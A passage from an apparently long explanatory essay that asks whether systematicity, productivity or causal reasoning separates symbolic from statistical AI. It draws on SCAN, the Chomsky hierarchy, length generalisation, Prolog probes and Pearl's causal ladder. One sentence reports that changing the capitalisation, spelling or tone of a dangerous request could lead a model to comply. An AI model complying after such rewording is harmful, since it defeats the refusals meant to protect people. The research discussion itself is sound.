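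3. A classical system explains it. The two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different positions, and the machinery that can build one can build the other.
4. A connectionist network does not explain it. Its states represent things, but they lack meaningful parts that its processes could respond to, so nothing prevents it from having one thought without the other.
5. An engineer can make a network that does build structured expressions. But the symbol system running on such a network explains its systematicity, and the network is only the hardware.

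By this argument, a network either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements a classical system. In the second case, connectionism is a theory of the brain's wiring, and the classical theory of the mind stands.

Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of inferring A from "A and B". A classical machine has a rule that extracts A from any expression of this form, whatever A and B are. In the kind of network they describe, activity in a unit for "A and B" excites a unit for "A", typically because the two occurred together in training. A network that has learned to do this for one pair of sentences may not be able to do it for another, even if the other pair only rearranges the same words.

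Step 3 is the weak point. Being able to put the same symbols in different positions makes systematicity possible but doesn't guarantee it. A programmer can write a grammar that lists "dogs" only as a subject and "cats" only as an object. This program accepts "dogs chase cats", rejects "cats chase dogs", and is as symbolic as any other parser. Classical systems are systematic when their designers choose general rules, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why a mind would have general rules rather than a patchwork of special ones. An AI system can therefore be symbolic without being systematic.

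The second half of the dilemma risks being true by definition, as the similar claim about explicit rules did, unless there is a separate test of what a network implements, which requires looking inside the network.

### Are people that systematic?

Some critics denied that there was so much to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses the philosopher Kent Johnson's argument that words do not fall into neat, interchangeable classes. People who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not know what to make of "within a watch", and those who understand "halfway closed" and "firmly believed" may not understand "halfway believed". Reasoning is also uneven. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that knowledge about the world interferes with both people's and language models' judgments of whether an argument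 is logically valid.

These examples show that the first premise needs qualifying, but most of it still holds. "Within a watch" sounds strange to anyone, whereas it would be very surprising to meet someone who understood "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs".

Other critics accepted the premise and built networks that were meant to be systematic, some of them with the compressed representations that van Gelder described. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by Pollack, Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others, and finds it generally unclear whether they showed what their supporters hoped. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that the standard networks of the time, as researchers used them, could not show systematicity in a strong sense. It was hard to tell whether a network was systematic partly because nobody had agreed on how different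 the test sentences had to be from the training sentences.

### "Jump twice"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made that difference explicit in 2018 with the SCAN test. SCAN is a miniature language of 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" means turning left and then walking. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to translate commands into actions.

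When the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best one translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Lake and Baroni then changed only which commands they held back. The training set included "jump" on its own, and "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but no combinations with "jump". The best network translated only about 1% of the missing commands, such as "jump twice", correctly, whereas a person who learns that "to dax" is some new action immediately understands "dax twice".

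This was about as clear an example of Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book as anyone had produced. The near-perfect score on the random split also showed how little an ordinary test reveals, since almost every held-back command closely resembled commands in the training set. But when the isolated command was "turn left", the networks got about 90% of its combinations right, presumably because they had practised turning left in commands like "walk left". They could generalise, but how well depended heavily on which examples they had seen. By contrast, a short list of hand-written rules translates every SCAN command perfectly, whatever the split.

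Newer architectures alone did not solve the problem. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues report that networks using them still failed to generalise systematically after training on perfectly systematic data.

### Practice at composing

Changing the training helped much more than changing the network. In meta-learning, a network is trained on a long series of small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. An ordinary network computes an output f(x) from an input x, with weights fitted to a single body of examples. In this version of meta-learning, the network computes f(x, D), where D is a handful of study examples supplied with the question. D is different in every problem, and so is the meaning of "dax", so the network can't succeed by memorising what the word means. It has to infer the meanings from the study examples and combine them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and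 the network is tested on an invented language that was not in its training.

Lake and Baroni used this method in a 2023 paper in *Nature* and compared the network with people. They gave 25 adults 14 examples of a language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" is a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. On new combinations, the participants produced the correct sequence about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The two also made similar mistakes, such as translating each word as one circle even when the word was an operation. A program that applied the rules perfectly would have scored 100%, which would have made it a worse model of a person. Networks trained this way also got nearly all of SCAN's missing "jump" commands right, but they still failed when a command required a longer sequence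 of actions than any they had practised.

The result undermines the claim that a standard neural network can't learn to be systematic. It is weaker evidence that symbols are unnecessary, because the researchers generated the practice problems from symbolic grammars. Griffiths and colleagues point out more generally that the neural networks that behave compositionally have trained on the products of symbolic systems, whether invented grammars, computer code or ordinary language. People learn from such material too, but from much less of it.

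### Language and image models

Nobody designed large language models to pass tests like SCAN, but their training may work partly as meta-learning. A long text often introduces a name or notation and then uses it in new combinations, so a model has to learn its meaning from the context to predict what comes next.

Griffiths and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the gap between people and networks was "smaller than ever before". Language models could combine things that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as by writing a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem. They were also increasingly fluent in programming languages, where a misplaced part ruins the whole program. Image generators could draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they sometimes gave a property to the wrong object and had trouble with many attributes at once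 and with rare combinations. People and models did about equally well at checking whether a picture matched its description.

Much of this evidence is anecdotal, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted more diagnostic tests, such as puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a hard set of such puzzles, many of which require several rules at once. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The puzzles also test perception and guesswork, so the score is not a pure measure of compositionality, but a system that could only repeat familiar combinations would score far lower.

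Griffiths and colleagues also list failures that look more like piecemeal learning. Changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request could lead a model to comply with it, even though the meaning was the same. This is a serious defect in a model that is supposed to refuse such requests, but it doesn't distinguish the traditions well, because Outlook's keyword patterns would also miss a spam phrase with one letter changed.

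The recurrent networks of 2018 and the language models of 2026 are equally statistical but at opposite ends of the scale for systematicity, mostly because of differences in training, size and architecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also describes a consequence for linguistics. Philosophers have long argued that people must process language compositionally, because nothing else would explain how they understand new combinations of words. If language models turn out to manage this some other way, that argument is much weaker.

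### Maps

The systematicity argument also assumes that parts which combine must do so roughly as words do in a sentence. Road signs are an exception. A red circle with a diagonal bar forbids whatever is pictured inside it, whether a left turn or a truck, and the parts contribute to the meaning in much the same way from sign to sign. Philosophers including Roberto Casati, Achille Varzi and Elisabeth Camp have analyzed maps in a similar way.

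Suppose a village map has a cross for the church and a mug for the pub. What the map represents depends on what the markers stand for and where they are on the paper. Replacing the cross with a steeple that also stands for a church doesn't change what the map represents, so the map passes the synonym test. It is also systematic, because anyone who can read a map with the church north of the pub can read one with the pub north of the church.

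But a map has no subject, verb or reading order. A marker's position also varies continuously rather than coming from a fixed list of tokens, so moving the cross by a millimetre changes the church's represented location by some metres. Adding a school to the map shows its distance from both the church and the pub, which sentences would have to state separately. A sentence can easily express that the village has either a church or a pub, but it is hard to see how an ordinary map could do so without using words.

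Maps show that a representation can be compositional and systematic even when much of its content lies in continuous quantities, which people usually associate with neural networks. They do not show that a system can do without any parts, because a map's markers are physically present on the paper. Navlab's navigator, the symbolic part of the vehicle, worked from a map.

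## Does productivity mark the boundary?

A system that builds expressions out of parts need not stop at any particular size. Linguists use the term "productivity" for the ability to produce or process endlessly many new expressions from a finite stock of words and rules, traditionally described as "infinite use of finite means". Those who use productivity to classify AI claim that symbolic systems can handle new expressions without limit, while statistical systems can only repeat their training data or something close to it.

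### Novelty and unboundedness

Six words and four rules are enough for an infinite language:

- S → it's raining
- S → N knows that S
- N → Ann
- N → Bob

The arrow means "can become", S stands for a sentence, and N stands for a name. The rule for "knows" is recursive because it makes a sentence out of a smaller sentence. Using it twice gives "Ann knows that Bob knows that it's raining". There are 1,024 sentences that use it ten times and over a million that use it twenty times, and there is no longest sentence.

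Griffiths and colleagues distinguish two abilities, and this grammar has both. Novelty is the ability to produce or process something that has never come up before. Unboundedness is the ability to handle an unlimited range of expressions. A system can have novelty without unboundedness. For example, a sentence with three blanks and 100 possible words for each has only a million versions, even though nobody has ever written most of them.

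Neural networks can clearly produce new sentence structures. Griffiths and colleagues report a 2023 finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. A mistake such as "the dog are barking" is also likely to be new. But GPT-2's sentences mostly obeyed the rules of syntax, though they were less reliable about facts.

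Some statistical models handle new combinations of words badly. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts each word from how often it followed the preceding words in training. Its training data mention going to the shelter to adopt a dog, a puppy and a kitten, but never a cat. Unless someone adds a correction for unseen cases, the model gives "cat" a probability of zero in that context, because it treats each word as a separate entry in a table. A neural network with distributed representations can avoid this because its patterns for "cat" and "kitten" overlap. The neural network is therefore more productive on this measure, even though it is the less symbolic of the two models.

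### "Very very good"

Unboundedness sounds much harder for a statistical system, but a very simple one can have it. A word-pair model chooses each word by looking only at the word before. The standard way to fit one, as Cotterell and colleagues explain, is to divide two counts:

P(next word | this word) = (number of times the pair occurs) / (number of times this word occurs)

Suppose the only training data is the phrase "very very good". One "very" comes before another "very", and the other comes before "good", so each continuation gets a probability of one half. The model always starts with "very" and always stops after "good". It therefore produces "very good" with probability 1/2, "very very good" with probability 1/4, and in general n "very"s followed by "good" with probability (1/2)ⁿ. These are infinitely many different strings, and their probabilities add up correctly:

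1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

The sum matters because a model that chooses one word at a time might never finish. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin. If the first toss is heads, every later toss is heads too. If the first toss is tails, each later step is equally likely to give tails again or end the sequence. The finite sequences then have a total probability of only one half, and the other half belongs to the endless run of heads. In the word-pair model, the probabilities of the finite sequences sum to one.

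This model is plainly statistical, since it consists of frequencies from its training data, yet it can generate infinitely many strings after training on only three words. It generates the same strings as a grammar with the two rules S → very S and S → very good. Counting the model as symbolic because it matches this grammar would save the criterion, but only by reclassifying one of the clearest examples of a statistical model.

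### Matching a's with b's

A word-pair model cannot capture some infinite sets of strings. One example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules generate them all, X → aXb and X → nothing. A word-pair model trained on these strings learns that a can be followed by a or b, and that b can be followed by b or the end of the string. It will generate aabb, but also aab and abbb, because it keeps no count of the a's.

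Looking further back helps only up to a point. Any machine with a fixed number of internal states has the same problem. If it has five states, it must be in one of them after reading one, two, three, four, five or six a's, so at least two of these six counts leave it in the same state. If those counts are two and five, the machine processes whatever follows in the same way, so if it accepts aabb it must also accept aaaaabb.

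English has nested sentences such as "The cat the dog the mouse startled barked at likes to cuddle", in which three nouns come first and then their three verbs in reverse order. English grammar seems to allow any number of these noun-verb pairs, so Cotterell and colleagues conclude that no machine with finitely many states can capture that grammar.

The linguist Noam Chomsky arranged such patterns in a hierarchy in 1956, and each level corresponds to a kind of memory. The lowest level, which includes "very very good", needs only a fixed number of states. The next level adds a stack, an unlimited pile of notes from which the machine can read only the top one. To match a's with b's, the machine adds a note for every a and removes one for every b. A stack returns its notes in reverse order, so it can reverse a string but not repeat one. Repeating a string requires the level above, where the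 machine can move back and forth along a tape. At the top level, the tape is unlimited and the machine is a universal computer.

None of these levels depends on whether a system uses probabilities. If a grammar replaces X with aXb half the time and with nothing the other half, it produces n a's followed by n b's with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, so it is as statistical as the word-pair model. A five-state machine written by hand in pure logic can't match n a's with n b's for every n.

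Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether trained networks follow the same pattern. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The networks included ordinary recurrent networks, recurrent networks with a stack or a tape, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. The table gives the percentage of symbols that the best network of each kind got right on three of the tasks. Guessing would score 50%.

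| Task | Memory required | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | Fixed states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Repeat a string | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 53 |

The recurrent networks match the theory well. Delétang and colleagues also examined the inner workings of a network that had learned to reverse strings, and found that it used the textbook method of adding symbols to its stack until the input ended and then removing them one by one. The researchers supplied the stack, but the network learned how to use it through training alone, so a system can acquire a general recursive procedure by fitting data.

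The transformers do not fit the hierarchy. They failed the odd-and-even task, one of the easiest, but scored 92% at sorting, which belongs to a much higher level. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the numbers marking each symbol's position, because positions beyond 40 had values that had not appeared in training. In the main tests, the networks also could not read their own output, so they could not work through a problem in writing. More data and longer training did not help.

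### Finite machines and finite people

Nobody can observe an unbounded capacity, and taken literally, no system has one, symbolic or otherwise. A laptop has a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking it has finitely many states, and a parser running on it will fail on a long enough sentence. People are even more limited, and Cotterell and colleagues note that nesting more than three deep is rare in actual language.

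The usual reply draws on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is the underlying knowledge, such as the rules of a grammar, and performance is what someone does with it on a given occasion, with limited time, memory and attention. A person who knows how to add can in principle add numbers of any length, even though everyone makes mistakes eventually and nobody lives long enough to add numbers with a trillion digits.

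The memory explanation makes testable predictions. If the limit lies in memory, more time or a pencil and paper should help people understand nested sentences, and they do. Sentences should also get gradually harder with each level of nesting. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" with "John ate apple the". English speakers struggle with the mouse sentence, and struggle more with each further level, whereas "John ate apple the" is simply wrong.

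Some connectionists were not persuaded. David Rumelhart and James McClelland argued in 1986 that people are so bad at nested sentences that recursion can't be the essence of human thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people find other recursive sentences easy, such as the nursery rhyme about Jack's house, with its "dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". The rhyme is a good example of unboundedness, but it doesn't show that people have anything like a stack, because each new clause goes on the end. A machine with finitely many states could produce it in much the same way as "very very good".

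Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the idealisation was justified in linguistics. Among other things, it rules out storing every answer in a list. But they recognised that their opponents could reject it, so they set productivity aside and relied mainly on systematicity. People who understand "dogs chase cats" also understand "cats chase dogs", and this fact about short sentences leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about infinity.

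### Are networks entitled to the same reply?

Even if people's failures on long sentences don't count against their competence, Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks' failures could not be excused in the same way. An engineer can give a Turing machine more tape without changing its program, so it makes sense to ask what the program would do with unlimited tape. But adding units to a network changes its connections, which makes it a different network.

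That was a fair description of the networks of 1988, but it applies less well to language models. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a paper on models with fixed memory, excludes transformers from that class because their memory grows with the length of the text. The amount of memory a language model has can therefore change while its weights stay the same.

Several philosophers and AI researchers now extend the defence to language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure isn't evidence that a model lacks a capacity if an equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a test in the required format, although the probabilities it assigns to the answers show that it can tell the right ones from the wrong ones. These are sensible precautions, but they could excuse any failure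 unless there is independent evidence of the competence.

Ziv and colleagues deny that language models have a linguistic competence distinct from their performance. They see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how the models handle nested sentences. They also point out that a model directly provides only the probability of a string, and a low probability doesn't show whether the string is ungrammatical or merely unusual.

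An experiment on a different task suggests that memory can matter a great deal. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. This took 196 calls to software tools, which did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next without an error. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 196 correctly only about 14% of the time. On one provider's servers, 34 of 105 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct.

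When Pai and Xian stopped feeding the model's earlier reasoning back to it, its success rate collapsed, even though the weights, instructions and input were the same. This is close to taking away someone's pencil and paper, and Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that kind of evidence in the human case. Oddly, the model also failed, usually within the first 24 calls, when the same reasoning was moved word for word from its special channel into the model's ordinary messages. The model evidently had a habit of using notes in one particular place, which is a narrower ability than that of a person with a notepad.

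### Longer inputs

"Length generalisation" is the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training. Measuring it is the closest thing to a practical test of unboundedness, and the results are mixed. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and others. Networks trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, even with 3 billion weights, but training on 30-digit numbers carried over to 60-digit ones.

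Better training can extend the range much further. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a transformer that learned addition from 2 million sums with numbers of up to 16 digits, written last digit first. It then repeatedly answered sums one digit longer and trained on its own answers, reaching 100 digits with almost no mistakes and no further help. Because its weights changed in every round, this is better evidence that it could keep learning than that it had an unbounded competence from the start.

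Another approach is to keep each segment of reasoning short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports Sudoku experiments in which a transformer summarised its reasoning as it went. The segments stayed about as long as in training, while the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper also reports that much longer inputs are still hard to handle reliably.

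There is also a theoretical limit on what testing can establish. Yang and colleagues asked how long the training examples must be before a perfect fit guarantees correct answers at every length. They proved that no algorithm can calculate such a length for idealised transformers with two or more layers. A sufficient length can be calculated for real transformers, which round their numbers to a fixed precision, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Hand-written grammars have the same limit as the idealised transformers. No algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars of the kind that match a's with b's generate the same strings, so no algorithm can calculate a length at which testing them could stop.

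Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) make the clearest recent comparison between language models and a symbolic program in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. They gave eight models sets of facts and rules in Prolog and asked whether a given statement followed. The proofs were up to 22 steps deep but involved no backtracking or recursion. An ordinary Prolog interpreter took about half a second on the largest problems. Beyond a depth of 10, most of the models did little better than guessing. The best, GPT-5.5, was nearly perfect on shallow problems and right 67% of the time at depth 20, where guessing would score 50%.

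Because deeper proofs also came with longer texts, Al-Negheimish and colleagues retested four of the models on texts of constant length. Average accuracy still fell from about 86% for facts stated outright to 68% at depth 10. They capped the length of the models' answers, and some of the smaller models ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, so part of the decline reflects performance in Chomsky's sense. Models have also improved since. But the cap doesn't easily explain GPT-5.5's mistakes on provable statements. Its reasoning summaries typically started correctly but then listed a necessary fact as missing when it was in the text.

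A Prolog interpreter has limits too, but it fails when it runs out of time or memory, and with more of either it gets the same proof right. This reliability over long chains is probably what people mean when they say that only symbolic systems are productive. It is an advantage over the language models in this test, but it comes from Prolog's general procedure for finding proofs, which a fixed list of keyword patterns like Outlook's lacks.

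## Does causal reasoning mark the boundary?

A Prolog interpreter can follow a chain of rules until it runs out of memory, but the rules need not describe causes. Some critics of neural networks draw the boundary at causal reasoning instead. On this criterion, symbolic systems reason about causes, while statistical systems only capture which things tend to occur together. Belle and Marcus (2026) write in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that neural networks "cannot effectively differentiate between causality and correlation". In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) reports a similar view from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that neural networks can handle only associations.

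Bright red text was a sign of spam, and that correlation was enough for Graham's spam filter to sort mail. But changing the color of an email's text does not change whether it is spam. Causal reasoning means answering questions about what would happen if someone took an action, or what would have happened if things had been different. The filter's word counts can't answer either kind of question on their own.

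### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl arranged such questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give medical examples:

- Association (seeing): what does a symptom tell us about the disease?
- Intervention (doing): if I take aspirin, will it cure my headache?
- Counterfactual (imagining): was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

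All three kinds of question have exact answers in a structural causal model. Its background variables get their values from outside the model, according to a probability distribution. Each remaining variable has an equation that computes its value from the background variables and other variables in the model.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice. The dice are the background variables, X is their sum and Y is their difference. Anyone who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. Now suppose that the person announcing the sum always says "2", whatever the dice show. The announcement has no influence on the dice, so the probability of a difference of 0 is the same as it always was, 1/6. Pearl writes this kind of intervention with the do-operator:

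P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1, but P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6

To calculate the effect of do(X = 2), one replaces the equation for X with the constant 2 and leaves everything else unchanged.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

A 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments by the urologist C. R. Charig and colleagues is the standard example of how seeing and doing can differ. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture. The table shows how many patients each treatment cured.

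| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large kidney stones but worse overall, because doctors mostly used it for large stones, which are harder to treat.

To find out what would happen if everyone had the same treatment, let Z be the size of the stone, X the treatment and Y the outcome. Size influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and treatment influences the outcome. The probability of any combination is then

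P(x, y, z) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

The middle factor describes how doctors chose a treatment after seeing the stone. Under do(x) nobody chooses, so that factor disappears:

P(y, z | do(x)) = P(z) × P(y | x, z)

Adding up the results for all stone sizes gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over z

The ordinary cure rate, P(y | x), is almost the same sum, but with P(z | x) in place of P(z). In other words, the ordinary rate weights each stone size by how common it was among patients who had that treatment, while the adjusted rate weights it by how common it was among all patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so the adjusted rates are

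Treatment A: 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83

Treatment B: 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

Treatment A is now ahead, by about the same margin as it was behind.

The calculation assumes that nothing except stone size influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the table can't confirm that. It also assumes that the treatment did not affect Z. Suppose the same numbers came from a drug trial in which Z was the patient's blood pressure a week after treatment. If the drug worked by lowering blood pressure, adjusting for Z would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure, and the unadjusted comparison could be the right one. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, they can't determine which comparison is right.

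Answering counterfactual questions takes even more information. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who takes it. Doctors give it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom happen to be resistant. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

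One can then ask whether the drug would have saved the untreated patients who died. No experiment can answer this directly, because nobody can go back and treat them differently. With the full structural model, one takes every setting of the background variables that fits what happened, reruns the equations with the treatment changed, and adds up the probabilities. The drug would have saved only about 2% of these patients, and it would have killed about 89% of the untreated patients who survived. The doctors were evidently choosing well, even though giving the drug to everyone would be disastrous.

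### What observations leave open

In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost any structural causal model, knowing everything on one rung still leaves some questions on the rungs above without a determinate answer. "Almost any" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing.

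Their proof works by constructing models that match on the lower rung but differ on the higher one. One such pair uses two fair coins per patient. In the first model, one coin determines whether the patient gets a treatment and the other determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second model, patients get the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if their first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure anyone whose coins came up tails and then heads, but these patients never get it because their coins don't match. Both models predict that half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover, so no number of observations can tell the models apart. But treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first model and raise it to 75% in the second.

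This limit comes from the information available, so it applies to a logic program with only observational data as much as to a neural network. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the ladder is independent of Chomsky's hierarchy. Even a universal computer with unlimited time and memory can't work out the effects of actions from observations alone.

The theorem is also compatible with inferring causes from observations. The kidney-stone calculation used only observations and an assumption about which variables influence which. Under further assumptions, observations can even determine part of the causal diagram. Suppose that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden causes and no effects that cancel out exactly, A and B must both be causes of C. If C caused them both, or if A influenced B through C, then A and B would be correlated.

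Learning by predicting text does not by itself confine a language model to the first rung, because much text describes interventions. A medical paper may report that doctors assigned a drug at random and that patients who received it survived less often. The model has only observed a document, but the document contains the result of an experiment. Drawing a conclusion about the drug from that document requires assuming that such reports are mostly true, whether the reader is a model or a human.

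Systems that act can also run their own experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards, on the second rung. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an agent generally cannot predict the results of its own actions from recordings of other agents alone. The other agents may have been responding to something the recordings leave out, as the doctors treating kidney stones were.

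### Are causal models symbolic or statistical?

A causal diagram looks symbolic because it consists of named variables joined by arrows. Pearl's "do-calculus" has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. The aim is to reach an expression without the operator, which can be estimated from ordinary data. Given the diagram for kidney stones, a program can derive the adjustment formula without any patient data, much as the Logic Theorist derived theorems.

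But someone has to estimate the probabilities in the formula. The 93% comes from counting 87 patients, just as the spam filter's figures came from counting messages. Bareinboim (2025) describes a "causal inference engine" with three inputs: a question, a model that encodes assumptions, and data. The engine first checks whether the assumptions and data together are enough to answer the question.

*"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review of their popular book on causation, calls this a division of labour, in which the arrows are qualitative "if-then" statements and statistics and machine learning supply the "how much". That is a fair description of the kidney-stone example, but a program can also learn some of the arrows from data and an expert can supply some of the probabilities, so the two jobs don't divide neatly between the two camps. Belle and Marcus call Bayesian networks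 (similar diagrams whose arrows need not stand for causes) and causal networks "a reasonable compromise" between expert knowledge and statistical information. In a footnote, they also acknowledge that combining neural networks with symbols does not directly address causality, although symbolic structures might express causal knowledge. This is a significant concession from two strong advocates of symbolic methods, because it means that symbols alone don't provide causal reasoning.

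### Why "if A then B" is not a causal claim

The rules in symbolic systems have the form "if A then B", but this doesn't show that the systems reason about causes. In logic, such a statement excludes only the case where A is true and B is false. It doesn't imply that A causes B, or even that the two are connected.

Suppose the rule "if a storm is coming, the barometer falls" has no exceptions. If the barometer has not fallen, it follows that no storm is coming. This is a good inference for someone who has just read the barometer, but a bad one for someone who has glued the needle in place. The logic is the same in both cases because "the barometer has not fallen" is the same sentence however it came to be true. The do-operator distinguishes the two cases by representing the gluing as the deletion of the equation that links the barometer to the weather, so the needle's position is no longer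 evidence about storms.

A rule can also go from effect to cause. "If the street is wet, it has rained" is a useful rule for a diagnostic program, and MYCIN likewise reasoned from laboratory findings to the bacteria that caused them. A programmer can add causal information to a symbolic system, for instance by specifying which rules an action suspends, but symbolic systems can work without it, as the Logic Theorist did.

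d'Avila Garcez makes the best case for getting causal reasoning out of such rules. Suppose that a neural network has learned only correlations, and that an algorithm extracts from it the rule A → B, where A and B each stand for activity in a set of units. A person can then ask what would happen if B were false, or what is the smallest change to A that would bring the probability of B below 0.5. d'Avila Garcez concludes that interventions and even counterfactual explanations become possible.

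These questions are useful, for example to someone who wants to know why a network turned down a loan. But as d'Avila Garcez notes, the extracted rule is meant to make sense of the network, not to represent the world. It may show that the network would have approved the loan if the applicant had owned a house, but not whether buying a house would make the applicant more likely to repay. The rule could also mislead about the network itself. Two sets of units, A and B, can be active together because both respond to the same input. Forcing A on would then do nothing to B, so establishing that A drives B requires an experiment on the network.

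### Parrots and ladders

Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that causal models had accomplished and that he considered "beyond reach of associational learning systems". Language models later began to answer causal questions fluently. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that the models were reciting causal facts that people had discovered. The models' training text contains sentences stating that smoking causes cancer or that altitude affects temperature, and a model can repeat such facts by learning which words go together in those sentences. Zečević and colleagues concluded that language models "cannot be causal" and that those of the time were weak even at reciting.

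Most people also learned from others that smoking causes cancer, so a better test of the parrot hypothesis is whether a model can answer causal questions whose answers are not in its training text. Two benchmarks from 2023 were meant to provide such questions. According to *Causals* (2026), Corr2Cause contains more than 200,000 artificial examples in which the model is told which variables are correlated and must work out what causal structure follows, much as in the example with A, B and C. CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions from all three of Pearl's rungs. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes a version of CLadder with 10,112 questions, some of which use made-up words, such as "zory affects gwet", so that the model can't rely on familiar facts.

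Jin and colleagues, who created CLadder, concluded in 2023 that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". Newer models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores are much weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they seem, because the program that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered correctly with the same shortcut that gives the wrong answer for kidney stones, which is to compare the first two probabilities in the text and check whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

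Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of CLadder's questions, and it answered 87% correctly. They also took four language models that had probably never seen CLadder and trained them on 16,000 examples. The models' accuracy rose from between 52% and 64% to above 94% in all four cases, even though the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. In another experiment, they removed the description of the causal diagram from the questions. Formal causal reasoning should be impossible without it, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions.

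Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models were trained on CLadder questions and learned the patterns. They can't confirm this, because the developers don't publish the training data, and a capable model might also find the shortcut without having trained on the questions. Either way, a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning. It is also not evidence that the models lack the ability, since a system that reasoned perfectly would score high too.

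*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that CLadder supplies all the information needed to answer its questions, so it never tests whether a model can recognize when the evidence is too weak for a causal conclusion. Outside a test, someone has to decide what evidence to collect.

### Mending a greenhouse

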